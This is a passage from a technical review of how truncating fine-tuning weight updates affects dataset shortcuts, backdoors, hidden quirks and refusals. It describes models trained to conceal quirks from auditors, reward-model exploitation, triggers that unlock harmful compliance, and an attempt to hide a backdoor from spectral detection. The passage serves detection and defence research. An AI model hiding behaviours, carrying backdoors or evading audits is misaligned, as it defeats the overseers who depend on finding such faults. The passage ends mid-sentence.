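One of their datasets, CivilComments, contains online comments labeled for toxicity. Comments that mention an identity group, such as a religion, are labeled toxic more often than others. A model can therefore learn to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. This helps on most of the training data, but the model may flag a harmless remark such as "My mosque is holding a bake sale."

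The shortcut gives the right answer for a majority of examples and the wrong one for a minority. Sun and Troitskii measure a model's reliance on it by comparing the two groups:

gap = accuracy on the majority group − accuracy on the minority group

A model with accuracies of 90 and 70 percent has a gap of 20 points, and one that doesn't use the shortcut should have a gap near zero. In the other three datasets, the shortcut is word overlap. The task in MNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, in QQP whether two questions mean the same thing, and in FEVER whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. In all three, the two texts tend to share more words when the answer is yes.

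### Truncating the update

Sun and Troitskii fine-tuned all the weights of three chat models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, three times on each dataset. They then edited each fine-tuned model in four steps:

1. Subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights to get ΔW for each matrix.
2. Compute the SVD of each ΔW.
3. Keep a fixed share of the components, starting with the largest singular values, and set the rest to zero. The share ranged from 90 down to 5 percent.
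4. Add the truncated update back to the base weights and measure accuracy and the gap, without further training.

The table shows the largest reduction in the gap achieved while losing less than 2 percentage points of accuracy, with the share of components kept in parentheses.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 68% (20%) | 42% (20%) | 60% (5%) |
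| MNLI | 41% (5%) | 23% (10%) | 45% (5%) |
| FEVER | 42% (20%) | 34% (15%) | 44% (10%) |
| QQP | 45% (5%) | 45% (5%) | 38% (5%) |

The gap shrank in all 12 cases. The paper's abstract reports reductions of up to fivefold on CivilComments, which would be 80 percent, but the largest reduction in the table is 68 percent, or about threefold. Keeping fewer components reduced the gap further in some models but also lowered accuracy more, and the fivefold figure may come from one of those results.

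The edit doesn't require group labels, but finding the best share to keep does, because nobody can compute the gap without them. Sun and Troitskii also picked the best share on the same validation data they report results on, so the reductions would probably be somewhat smaller on new data.

The edit removed 80 to 95 percent of the components, so "tail" is meant broadly here. Truncation weakened the shortcut more than the task, but more than half of the gap remained in 10 of the 12 cases, so most of the shortcut's effect usually survived in the top components. This result supports a weaker claim than version (b) of the hypothesis, which places the behavior mostly in the tail of ΔW.

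The accuracy figures can also mislead, because the validation sets give the groups equal weight. Suppose truncation changes accuracy from 90 to 83 percent on the majority group and from 70 to 77 percent on the minority group. The gap shrinks by 70 percent and the average stays at 80 percent, but accuracy would fall on data with the original mix of examples, where the majority group has more weight.

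### Ordering without a visible boundary

The singular values of these updates don't show where the task ends and the shortcut begins. In the feed-forward matrices that Sun and Troitskii examined, the top 73 to 78 percent of components, approximately, held 90 percent of the spectral energy, compared with about 80 percent under the Marchenko–Pastur law for a purely random matrix of the same shape. The spectra also looked nearly the same for every dataset.

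Their claim therefore concerns only the order of the directions. They propose that inputs relevant to the task act mainly through the top input directions of ΔW, and inputs relevant to the shortcut through the lower ones. They infer this from the effects of truncation and leave measuring the directions directly to future work.

In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) found a similar spectrum in the update to one of Llama-3.2-3B's feed-forward matrices. Only 30 of its 3,072 singular values exceeded their noise threshold, and the rest lay within the random bulk. On average, the bulk held 92 percent of the update's energy in the model's feed-forward up-projections but only 2.5 percent in its attention query matrices. If the updates in the shortcut study resemble the one to that feed-forward matrix, keeping 5 to 20 percent of the components retains all the outliers and a good part of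 the bulk.

The spectrum is so flat that truncation also makes the update much smaller. In a random matrix of this shape, the top 20 percent of the components hold about a third of the energy, so keeping only those shrinks the matrix to 57 percent of its size. Keeping only the top 5 percent shrinks it to about 31 percent. The real updates were slightly more concentrated, so they probably shrank a little less.

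### Smallest components, random components and LoRA

As controls, Sun and Troitskii kept only the smallest components or a random selection. On CivilComments, keeping the smallest made accuracy collapse faster than the gap shrank, and random selection gave results between those of keeping the smallest and keeping the largest. The order of the singular values therefore matters. However, the shortcut may have no special link to the tail. The same pattern would appear if it were spread evenly over all the components and the task were concentrated in the largest ones, because truncation would still preserve the task.

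Random selection is also a poor substitute for scaling the update down. Keeping a random third of the components leaves, on average, one third of each response that fine-tuning added, plus an error that depends on which components are kept. This error is larger than the proportionally reduced part of the update. Multiplying the whole update by a constant avoids this error.

Sun and Troitskii also trained LoRA updates with ranks from 16 to 256 on CivilComments. The higher ranks are comparable in rank to the truncated updates, since 20 percent of an 896-dimensional matrix in the smallest model is about 180 components. LoRA did not reduce the gap at equal accuracy. When a low rank gave a smaller gap, the model had also learned the task less well.

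A low-rank update can evidently encode both the task and the shortcut. Sun and Troitskii suggest that weak regularities can end up in the tail under full fine-tuning, while LoRA forces them into the same few directions as the task. Truncating the LoRA updates would test this more directly.

### When the shortcut is all there is to learn

As a boundary case, Sun and Troitskii added a fixed marker to the start of every negative film review in an IMDB training set. The marker predicted the label perfectly, so the model could learn to classify the training reviews from the marker alone. In the test set, half of the reviews in each class had the marker.

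The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 51 percent with a gap of 83 points, which works out to roughly 92 percent accuracy when the marker agreed with the label and 10 percent when it did not. The base model, which had never seen the marker, scored 88 percent with almost no gap. As Sun and Troitskii removed more of the update, accuracy rose and the gap shrank. With 5 percent of the components left, accuracy was 87 percent and the gap was about 4 points.

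They had predicted this result, reasoning that an update containing only a shortcut has no separate task signal in its top singular directions. But any method that shrinks ΔW to zero restores the base model, so the same result would follow even if the singular directions had no special role.

A comparison at equal truncation is more informative. With 20 percent of the components kept, the same model lost 68 percent of its gap on CivilComments but only about 24 percent on the marked reviews. The spectra were similar, so truncation should have shrunk the two updates by similar proportions, which means shrinkage alone does not determine how much of a shortcut survives. This is some evidence for ordering, although a perfectly reliable marker probably also has a stronger effect on the model's scores, and halving a very strong effect may change few answers.

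### Moving back toward the base model

Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that their results may reflect removal of the tail, a partial return to the base model, or both, and they do not separate the two. A partial return alone can close the gap. Suppose the base model favors the correct label by 1 point. Fine-tuning adds 2 points to the correct label, based on the comment's meaning, and 4 points to the label the shortcut suggests. When the shortcut is right, the correct label leads by 7 points. When it is wrong, the correct label trails by 1, so the model makes a mistake. If the whole update is multiplied by 0.4, the correct label leads by 3.4 and 0.2 points instead, and the model is right in both cases. The gap can close this way even if the task and the shortcut are spread identically across the singular directions.

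Something similar happens in real models. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) averaged an image classifier's weights from before and after fine-tuning, which halves ΔW without any SVD. In six tests on data that differed from the training data, such as satellite images with a geographic shift, accuracy was 1.7 to 23.2 points higher than with the full update. Accuracy on data like the training data fell by at most 0.3 points.

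To separate the explanations, an experimenter could scale each ΔW to the norm of its truncated version, then measure accuracy and the gap again. If scaling worked as well as truncation, the singular directions would not matter. If scaling left a larger gap at equal accuracy, the order of the directions would matter, as Sun and Troitskii propose. If scaling closed the gap equally well at equal norm but reduced task accuracy more, the task would be concentrated in the top directions, but the shortcut need not be concentrated in the tail.

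Abro and Tahir ran almost the same experiment to study forgetting, the loss of existing abilities during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, and then halved the norm of the update by either scaling or truncating it. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Base | Fine-tuned | Scaled | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
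| Winogrande (target task) | 63.9 | 89.7 | 85.7 | 89.3 |
| GSM8K (math) | 93.0 | 57.1 | 91.1 | 90.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 86.4 | 63.1 | 81.7 | 75.3 |
| HellaSwag (sentence endings) | 50.6 | 87.3 | 60.9 | 87.1 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 60.4 | 75.2 | 72.6 | 79.8 |

Fine-tuning had damaged performance on math and science, and scaling repaired both at least as well as truncation did. But scaling also lost most of the gain on HellaSwag and some of the gain on Winogrande, while truncation kept these gains. In a second test, on a Llama model with little damage to repair, truncation again kept more of the gain on MMLU than scaling did. These results suggest that the gains depended on the top of ΔW, but they don't suggest that the damage was concentrated in the tail.

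If shortcuts behave like forgetting, scaling would close the gap about as well as truncation but reduce accuracy more. This is only an analogy, because the model learns a shortcut, whereas forgetting is the loss of something it already had.

### When a shortcut sits at the top

Other unwanted regularities are at the very top of the update. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, whose theoretical bound appeared earlier, tested the idea with LoRA by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model to write insecure code. This made 59 percent of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned by one measure. They then took the strongest pair of singular directions from each matrix's update and retrained the model from the start, removing the part of every gradient that lay along that pair. The share of misaligned answers fell to zero, while the model still wrote vulnerable code in 92.3 percent of cases, down from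 93.9 percent.

The strength and consistency of the pattern may explain the difference. Every example of insecure code came from the same malicious persona, so every example could push the weights in a similar direction. Identity mentions appear in only some comments and predict the label imperfectly. Sun and Troitskii's own interpretation is that the dominant patterns go to the top of ΔW and the weaker, less consistent ones to the tail. On this view, a regularity's position depends on how strongly the data teaches it, regardless of whether the developer wants it. (Auditors who look for hidden behaviors by truncating ΔW to a single direction rely on such dominance.)

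A result from a less uniform dataset fits this view. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a model on financial advice from Reddit, 70 percent of which leaned politically right. Blocking the top directions removed a little more than half of the model's rightward drift on other topics, and the rest presumably depended on other directions. The comparison with Sun and Troitskii is loose because one study used LoRA and the other used full fine-tuning.

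The shortcut's location in the network varies too. Sun and Troitskii sometimes achieved much of the full reduction by truncating only the feed-forward matrices or only the second half of the layers, as on CivilComments with the smallest model. With the largest model on the same dataset, no subset of layers they tried came close. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) likewise found that no single layer of the vision models it studied contained the shortcut.

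### The warning about safety training

Sun and Troitskii tested only classification tasks, so their warning that truncation might also remove safety alignment is a conjecture. It would hold only if safety training left a weak pattern in the tail of ΔW and a stronger pattern outside the tail supported the model's other abilities. Perin and colleagues' result is evidence against this for one model trained on preference data. The conjecture could still hold for a model that learned to refuse from a few examples in a large instruction dataset.

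Truncating an update can also restore refusals lost in fine-tuning. Abro and Tahir fine-tuned models that already had safety training. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on Winogrande reduced its refusals of harmful requests from 96 to 81 percent, and truncating the update raised them to 94.5 percent. In Llama-3.2-3B, refusals fell from 88 to 75.5 percent and recovered to 84 percent. They did not report refusal rates for a scaled update, so the recovery may just come from moving back toward the base model.

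The choice of base model therefore matters. In these experiments, the base model already refused harmful requests, so moving the weights back toward it helped. If ΔW is instead the update from safety training, the base model has not yet learned to refuse, and any large enough reduction of ΔW will weaken refusal, whichever directions it removes.

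## Hidden quirks and backdoors in fine-tuning updates

Hidden quirks and backdoors are easier to track than dataset shortcuts, because researchers train them into a model deliberately and can check whether an edit removes them. Nobody plants the shortcuts, so researchers can only estimate how far a model relies on them. Many quirks and backdoors appear only in certain circumstances, such as after a secret phrase, and an ordinary benchmark would miss them, but they are often easy to find in the fine-tuning update, ΔW.

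### Models trained to hide a quirk

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents 56 models built to test methods of finding hidden behaviors. Each model has one of 14 quirks, such as flattering the user, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

They trained each model in two stages. The first produced the quirk, using a LoRA update of rank 64. Half of the models learned it from 6,000 chat transcripts, of which 3,000 demonstrated the quirk. The other half learned it from 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which a model called PRISM-4 had shown it. Many of the resulting models readily confessed when asked, so the second stage trained them not to. For this, Sheshadri and colleagues froze the first LoRA update, trained a second one and added the two together:

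ΔW = ΔW_quirk + ΔW_conceal

They then had an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, chat with each model and make ten guesses about its quirk. At least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of runs. The most useful tool raised this to 58.0 percent. It had another model write varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text instead of as a chat.

### Keeping only the strongest component

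Another group of researchers tried to undo the concealment by truncating ΔW. They had noticed that most matrices in one of these updates had a stable rank between 1 and 2. The strongest component's share of the spectral energy is 1 divided by the stable rank, so that component held at least half of the energy in those matrices. They proposed that the strongest component carries the quirk and the weaker ones carry the concealment. If so, truncating every matrix of ΔW to rank one would leave a model that has the quirk but no longer hides it.

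To test this, they asked each truncated model 15 questions that invited a confession and gave the answers to GPT-5, which made ten guesses at the quirk. They ran the experiment nine times. GPT-5 identified the quirk in 85 to 98 percent of cases for models trained on documents, but in only 18 to 38 percent for models trained on transcripts. One model's quirk was favoring Anthropic researchers. With the full update, its answers mentioned only that it hedged too much. After truncation, they mentioned that it might be too agreeable with users who claimed certain professional affiliations.

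The researchers suggest two reasons for the difference between documents and transcripts. Before the concealment training, models trained on documents confessed 59 percent of the time and those trained on transcripts only 10.5 percent, so truncation had less to uncover in the second group. The updates from transcripts also tended to have higher stable ranks, which may mean that the quirk and the concealment were less cleanly separated. A third possible reason is the amount of training. Both kinds of model saw their data once, in batches of eight, which comes to 5,000 steps for documents and 750 for transcripts. The longer training could have made the quirk's component larger relative to the concealment.

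In a brief follow-up, the researchers tested a model from an earlier project that had learned to exploit 52 biases of a reward model (the model that scores replies during reinforcement learning). One was a preference for numbers with a decimal place, even in advice to do "15.0 push-ups". The investigator could name up to ten biases. It identified none when ΔW had rank 1 and three each at ranks 2 and 3, and it suggested that reward models were involved only at rank 3. The stable ranks of this update were much higher than those in AuditBench, as expected if many separate habits occupy many directions.

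### Whether the strongest component is the quirk

The researchers call their explanation speculative because they have no strong theoretical reason to expect training to put two behaviors into separate singular components. If the quirk adds 3u₁v₁ᵀ and the concealment adds u₂v₂ᵀ, with u₁ perpendicular to u₂ and v₁ to v₂, truncation to rank one removes the concealment exactly. But if both respond to the same input direction v, their sum is (3u₁ + u₂)vᵀ, which has rank one, so truncation removes nothing. A shared input direction is plausible here, since both stages taught the model how to behave as PRISM-4.

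AuditBench makes a direct test possible because the two updates started out separate. If u and v are the top output and input directions of the combined ΔW, its largest singular value splits into two parts:

σ₁ = uᵀΔW_quirk v + uᵀΔW_conceal v

If the proposal is right, nearly all of σ₁ should come from the first part, and a model with only the weaker components should conceal its quirk better than it displays it.

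Some simpler controls are also missing. The most important is asking the models with their full updates the same 15 questions and having GPT-5 guess again. The AuditBench figures can't replace this baseline because they come from a different investigator that chose its own questions. They do suggest that truncation may be unnecessary, since Claude Haiku 4.5, using the plain-text tool, identified 83 to 87 percent of the quirks in models trained on documents, even though those models' concealment was intact.

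A second control would scale ΔW down instead of truncating it. Truncating a matrix with a stable rank of 2 to rank one reduces its Frobenius norm to 71 percent of the original. If shrinking the update weakens concealment more than it weakens the quirk, that reduction alone might be enough to make a model disclose the quirk.

The researchers add that their method needs the base model and that AuditBench is an easier test for it because each model has exactly one quirk. They also note that they tested only LoRA updates. Full fine-tuning usually spreads an update over many more directions.

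If the proposal is right, truncating the combined update would also remove safety training and keep the behavior it suppresses, because safety training, like concealment training, comes late and suppresses something the model has already learned. Perin and colleagues found that refusal sits at the top of its own update, but that would not prevent this, because a component's rank depends on what else is in ΔW. A refusal component with a gain of 2 ranks first when all the others are below 1, but it ranks behind any components with gains of 5 that an earlier stage of fine-tuning added.

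### Monitoring activations for backdoors

A backdoor is a behavior that a secret trigger sets off. For example, a model may refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a certain nonsense word. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) detects backdoors without the trigger or any of the fine-tuning data, but it needs the base model.

The method computes ΔW for the attention-output matrix and the feed-forward down-projection in each layer, and takes the top 20 output directions of each ΔW. While the model processes ordinary conversations, the method records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. It then flags any new input whose similarity to a direction falls outside that direction's range.

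After n − 1 ordinary inputs have set the range for a direction, the next ordinary input is equally likely to rank anywhere among all n, so it has a 1/n chance of being the new lowest and a 1/n chance of being the new highest. With t directions, the probability of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n, which is 4 percent for 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations. The measured rates were lower, at 0.2 to 0.7 percent.

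The researchers tested nine combinations of training method and trigger type, all with models that complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present. In eight of them, the method flagged 93 to 100 percent of triggered conversations by the end of the model's reply. In the ninth, a LoRA model with several alternative triggers, it flagged 67 percent. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the lower figure to trigger words such as "OpenAI" that also occur in ordinary conversations. That can't be the whole explanation, because the method still flagged only 70 percent on a model retrained with made-up trigger words. It did catch 53 percent of the triggers before the reply began, up from 27 percent.

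The same approach can detect questions about topics that a model has been trained to forget. It flagged 91 percent of them in a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, but only 36 percent in one that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity.

In one model, the direction that revealed a backdoor was the 12th strongest in an early layer's attention-output update, so truncating the update to rank one would have deleted it. This direction cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, whether or not the request was harmful.

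These backdoors may rank so high because their triggers were common in the fine-tuning data, even if users would rarely type them. In the models that Zhong and Raghunathan trained themselves, half of the 1,252 examples contained the trigger.

### Spectra of backdoored updates

A LoRA update is a small file that people share online and add to a base model, so a repository would benefit from screening uploads without running them. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, trained a simple classifier to do this for three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. For the update to each of the four attention matrices in one late layer, they computed five numbers:

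- the largest singular value
- the Frobenius norm
- the largest singular value divided by the sum of all of them
- the entropy of the singular values
- the kurtosis of the update's entries, which measures how heavy-tailed they are

For each base model, they trained the classifier on 400 clean and 100 backdoored updates. It then correctly classified all 100 new updates, half of which were backdoored. But the new backdoors used the same two triggers as the training ones, so the test does not show that the classifier would recognize an unfamiliar attack.

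The shape of the spectrum was more informative than its size. Used alone, the largest singular value and the norm had an average AUROC of 57 to 65 percent, where 50 percent is chance. The two measures of concentration reached 75 to 83 percent, and kurtosis reached 79 to 98 percent. Because Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues counted a difference in either direction as informative, these figures do not show that backdoored updates are always more concentrated.

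Their experiment also shows that the position of a backdoor can depend on how often it appears in the training data. The backdoors made the model output "HACKED". For one attention-output matrix of the Llama model, the researchers listed the 20 tokens that the top direction of ΔW promoted most. They recorded the rank of the first token related to "HACKED", or 21 if there was none.

| Share of training examples with the trigger | Average position of the first related token |
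|---|---|
| None (clean updates) | 21.0 |
| 1% | 20.4 |
| 3% | 9.6 |
| 5% | 4.8 |

At 1 percent, the word was almost never visible in the top direction, but the classifier still detected the backdoored updates. A behavior that is rare in the fine-tuning data can therefore change the spectrum of ΔW without dominating its top direction. This fits Sun and Troitskii's interpretation of the dataset shortcuts.

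Other studies differ on which statistic matters. *Z-PEFT* looks for similar spectral differences in individual attention heads. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that norms alone perfectly separated backdoored from clean updates in a test on Qwen 2.5 1.5B. But norms vary with learning rate and training length, so a threshold that works for one training recipe may fail for another.

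In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) recovered part of the trigger itself. The method measures how strongly ΔW in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are nearly useless because they mostly reflect changes common to all fine-tuning of the same base model. Even the scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measured how many standard deviations each token's score was from its average across several clean models. A token that scores 2.0 against a clean average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 stands out far more than one that scores 5.0 against an average of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

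With this correction, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. Yet when Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97 percent of the time. The early layers contained a clear trace of the trigger, but the backdoor did not depend on them. An attacker who knew the statistic could also train the model to hide the trace.

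### Repairing a model by removing directions

The detectors above look for unusual singular values or unusually strong responses, but a backdoor can leave the singular values almost unchanged. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images. It compared backdoored and clean updates to the small network that passes image features to the language model, using a visual pattern as the trigger. The two kinds of update had nearly identical singular values, but a few of their top input directions differed.

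For example, suppose a clean update has gains of 5 and 2 along the first and second axes, and a backdoored one has the same gains along the first and third. Both have the same singular values, so no statistic based on those values alone can tell them apart. The planes in which they act do differ, with an angle of 0 degrees between them along the shared first axis and 90 degrees between the second and third axes.

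In the real updates, most of the top directions were within 30 degrees of the clean ones, while one was more than 70 degrees away. Yang and colleagues call this "direction hijacking", because the backdoor redirects part of the update instead of adding rank or energy to it. To find the redirected part without a clean copy of the model, they fine-tuned the original weights for eight steps on 64 clean examples. They compared the top ten input directions of the two updates and put those more than 50 degrees from the clean ones into the columns of a matrix D. The repair subtracts only what the suspect update does along these directions:

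W_repaired = W − ΔW D Dᵀ

Before the repair, the trigger worked on 82 to 100 percent of test images. Afterwards, it worked on none in any of the 24 combinations of model, task and attack, and performance on ordinary images usually stayed about the same or improved. In one of four tests on models without a backdoor, the repair lowered the question-answering score from 71.0 to 66.9.

The controls suggest that the choice of directions mattered. The removed directions held only 3 to 15 percent of the update's energy. Removing the same number of random directions from the top ten left the trigger working on 37 to 71 percent of images on average. Removing the directions most similar to the clean ones left three of the six attacks working on 72 to 93 percent of images but nearly or completely disabled the other three. When Yang and colleagues kept only the redirected directions and deleted the rest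 of the update, the backdoor rarely worked, so it evidently depended on directions that the model also used for its ordinary task.

They also tried to move a backdoor out of the top of ΔW's spectrum by penalizing large singular values during training. The penalty compressed the top of the spectrum, lowering the largest singular value in one matrix from 3.94 to 1.46, but the backdoor stayed there. It still worked after training, but the repair reduced its success rate to between 0 and 7.6 percent.

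*ProjLens* (2026) found something similar in LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the same image models. For most of its backdoors, the strongest component held only about 20 percent of the variance in one of the two updated matrices, so no direction in the spectrum looked dedicated to the backdoor. But one backdoored model refused to answer whenever an image contained the trigger, and removing that component raised its accuracy on such images from 6 to 66 percent. Adding the strongest component of each matrix's update to a clean model did not recreate the backdoor at all, but adding the top three made it work 75 percent of the time. For a backdoor that appended a fixed sentence to captions, removing up to five components from one matrix made little difference.

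A single component can therefore be necessary for a backdoor without being sufficient. This matters for the AuditBench proposal because a confession after truncation to rank one shows that the model can still describe its quirk, but doesn't show that it still acts on it. Giving the truncated models tasks that normally elicit the quirk would test the behavior separately.

### The same backdoors in the finished weights

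All of these methods begin by subtracting the base model's weights. Zhong and Raghunathan tested whether this step is necessary by applying their monitor to the singular directions of the finished weights W. They used five models that other researchers had backdoored during reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of trigger-containing prompts that the monitor flagged before the model began to reply.

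| Model | Directions from ΔW | Directions from W |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 41.2% |
| 4 | 100% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

The monitor detected essentially every trigger in all five models when it used ΔW, but in only two when it used W. The researchers allowed about 10 percent false alarms with W and less than 2 percent with ΔW, which favored W. For models 1 and 4, the monitor using W flagged prompts with the trigger less often than ordinary conversations.

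A rare behavior can thus dominate ΔW without appearing among the leading directions of W. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that noise left over from the random starting weights hides it. Their explanation fits random matrix theory, in which a direction must be much stronger to be detectable in W than in a small update. Strong directions learned in pretraining could hide the behavior just as well.

The failures do not show that the backdoors lie in the tail of W, because a component missing from the top directions could also lie in the middle or be spread across thousands of directions. Running the monitor on the weakest directions and on random ones would help distinguish these cases. The two successes are also ambiguous, because a trigger may push activations along a strong pretrained direction that fine-tuning never changed.

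Compressing a model by mildly truncating W would delete a backdoor in the tail but barely weaken one spread through the bulk. Finding a backdoor at the top of ΔW doesn't show which will happen. Testing this would require truncating the finished weights of the five models step by step and measuring how often the trigger still works.

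## What low-rank compression does to safety behavior

Developers who want a smaller model also truncate its trained weights, usually without checking for backdoors or refusals. *Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025) measured how this affects privacy, ethical judgment, fairness and robustness to adversarial inputs. The main tests compressed LLaMA-2 13B with three methods: plain SVD, the weighted SVD of Hsu and colleagues, and BASEL, which chooses directions by their semantic importance. They used the base model, which Meta had not trained to refuse harmful requests.

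Each compressed model's label gives the share of the summed singular values it keeps, not the share of directions or parameters. For example, if a matrix has singular values of 10, 5, 3 and 2, keeping the top two preserves 75 percent of the sum, half the directions and 91 percent of the spectral energy (the sum of the squared singular values). In a large square random matrix, the 70 percent setting would keep about 44 percent of the directions and 87 percent of the parameters, and the 50 percent setting would keep about 28 percent of the directions and 55 percent of the parameters. A trained matrix with a more concentrated spectrum would keep fewer of both.

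### More leaks, but not for lack of refusals

Asante and colleagues tested privacy by putting names, phone numbers, email addresses and Social Security numbers into a conversation and then asking the model for them. The prompt contained either no examples or examples of an assistant refusing to disclose such data. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model refused, followed by the percentage for which it leaked the data.

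| Model | No examples: refused / leaked | Examples of refusing: refused / leaked |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 13B, uncompressed | 2.42 / 5.67 | 49.33 / 3.33 |
| Plain SVD, 70% | 0.00 / 47.25 | 48.96 / 23.63 |
| Plain SVD, 50% | 0.08 / 56.58 | 40.79 / 29.21 |
| Weighted SVD, 70% | 0.00 / 26.25 | 48.29 / 13.25 |
| BASEL, 70% | 0.00 / 42.00 | 8.88 / 21.42 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, uncompressed | 0.42 / 0.00 | 30.22 / 0.61 |

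Asante and colleagues conclude that compression disrupted the mechanisms that prevent leaks. Lost refusals cannot account for most of the increase in leakage. Without examples, the original model refused only 2.42 percent of requests, so losing every refusal could add at most 2.42 points to the leakage rate, which rose by about 42 points under plain SVD at 70 percent. With examples of refusing, refusals fell by 0.4 points and leakage rose by 20 points. Under BASEL, refusals fell by 40 points in the same test, yet leakage was slightly lower than under plain SVD.

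Most of the new leaks must therefore have replaced replies that neither refused nor disclosed anything. The paper doesn't describe those replies. The compressed model may have repeated its prompt more often, which would leak the personal data in it. The smaller uncompressed model almost never refused, yet it leaked nothing in the test without examples, so a low leakage rate does not require refusals.

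These refusals are a poor measure of safety training, because a base model that sees several examples of refusing is likely to continue the pattern. At the 70 percent setting, both plain and weighted SVD left this imitation almost intact. When the examples showed an assistant disclosing the data, the original model leaked it in 33.5 percent of cases and the compressed models leaked it in 29.5 to 34.3 percent.

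### Memorized email addresses

Compression had the opposite effect on data from the training set. Asante and colleagues gave the models 200 tokens of text from the Enron emails, a public collection of company correspondence, and checked whether they continued with the correct email address. Their leakage rate averages the success rates for the whole address, the part before the @ sign and the domain. Plain SVD at 70 percent reduced this rate from 3.99 to 0.11 percent.

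The baseline needs correcting or explaining, because the figures given for the original 7B and 13B models match, to rounding, those listed elsewhere in the paper for versions fine-tuned on math. The paper's other table lists the ordinary 13B model's leakage as 1.91 percent, which would make the reduction about 18-fold instead of 38-fold. If the compressed models also came from the math-tuned version, the larger figure would stand, but part of the effect would concern a fine-tuned model. Every compressed model leaked less than either baseline, so the direction of the result holds in both cases.

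The paper's explanation is that a lower-rank model has less capacity for exact sequences. *Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026) reports training experiments that fit this explanation. Its method subtracts a constant from every singular value at each training step, which shrinks weak directions proportionally more than strong ones. On handwritten digits with 60 percent of the training labels randomized, networks trained this way memorized fewer wrong labels and scored up to 17.8 points higher on clean test images than networks trained with ordinary weight decay.

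General damage would also reduce the leakage of email addresses, because the model has to get several tokens right in a row to reproduce one. Copying from the prompt may be less affected. In the curvature experiments described earlier, an edited model lost much of its recall from memory but still answered well when the prompt included the source text. A compressed model could likewise lose the ability to recall addresses from its training data but still repeat those in the conversation.

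### Scores that a damaged model can distort

The ethics test asked the models to label short scenarios as "wrong" or "not wrong". Without examples in the prompt, accuracy fell from 52.9 percent for the original model to 41.9, 12.8 and 5.0 percent when plain SVD kept 70, 50 and 30 percent of the singular value sum. A model with no moral knowledge should score around 50 percent by guessing, so a score of 5 percent suggests another problem. Asante and colleagues say they counted only definite answers, but the figures look as if the scoring treated unclear answers as errors. With examples in the prompt, the model compressed to 70 percent of the sum had an accuracy of 64.8 percent, slightly above the original's 63.1. Much of the drop without examples was therefore probably due to the models losing the ability to answer in the required format, rather than losing moral knowledge.

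The results on robustness are ambiguous for a similar reason. Asante and colleagues measured how far accuracy drops when an attacker rewords the inputs. A classifier that gives the same answer to every input has a drop of zero. In Qwen-2.5 7B, plain SVD at 50 percent cut the drop from 21.9 to 0.015 points on one task and from 63.4 to 0.02 points on another. These small drops could mean that the model is robust or that it no longer responds to its input, and the paper doesn't report the compressed models' accuracy on the original inputs.

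Its theoretical explanation is that truncation removes the smallest singular values and so lowers the condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest. The condition number falls only if one ignores the zeros that truncation leaves behind. Truncation doesn't change the largest singular value, which limits how much a matrix can amplify a disturbance.

In the fairness test, the models predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. The share predicted to earn more than that differed between demographic groups by 0.01 percentage points in the original model and by 2 points after plain SVD at 70 percent. But the original gap could be that small because the model gave almost everyone the same prediction. Without the original model's accuracy, it is hard to tell whether compression made the model less fair or only made its predictions more varied.

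### The argument from the refusal vector

Asante and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect truncation to weaken refusal. Their argument amounts to applying the lost-share formula from the section on perturbation theory to a refusal vector of the kind Arditi and colleagues found. As truncation removes more output directions, the lost part of the vector grows or stays the same.

The derivation is correct, but it holds for every output vector, including those a model needs for arithmetic or French grammar. For example, truncation could remove 10 percent of the refusal vector's squared length and 30 percent of the squared length of a vector needed for arithmetic. Both losses would be consistent with the theorem, but the damage to arithmetic would be greater. Testing version (c) of the hypothesis, that truncation damages the behavior sooner than general ability, requires measurements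 of both losses, which the paper does not provide.

The argument also treats one matrix in isolation, although another may supply the component this one has lost. Even if a truncated matrix can still produce the refusal vector, it may not do so in response to a harmful request, because truncation also removes input directions.

### Truncation that takes activations into account

Few developers would use plain SVD on a current model. *SVD-LLM* (2024) reports that removing 20 percent of the parameters this way raised perplexity to between 18,000 and 160,000 on four models with about 7 billion parameters. Guessing uniformly among LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 32,000. The paper's method, which accounts for activations, kept perplexity between 7 and 16.

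Activation-aware truncation looks for the rank-k matrix Ŵ that minimizes the error in the output instead of the error in the weights:

average of ‖(W − Ŵ)x‖² over sample activations x

The solution is simple. Run sample text through the model, collect the activations entering the matrix as the columns of X, and compute the SVD of the outputs, WX. If the columns of Uₖ are the top k output directions of WX, the best approximation is

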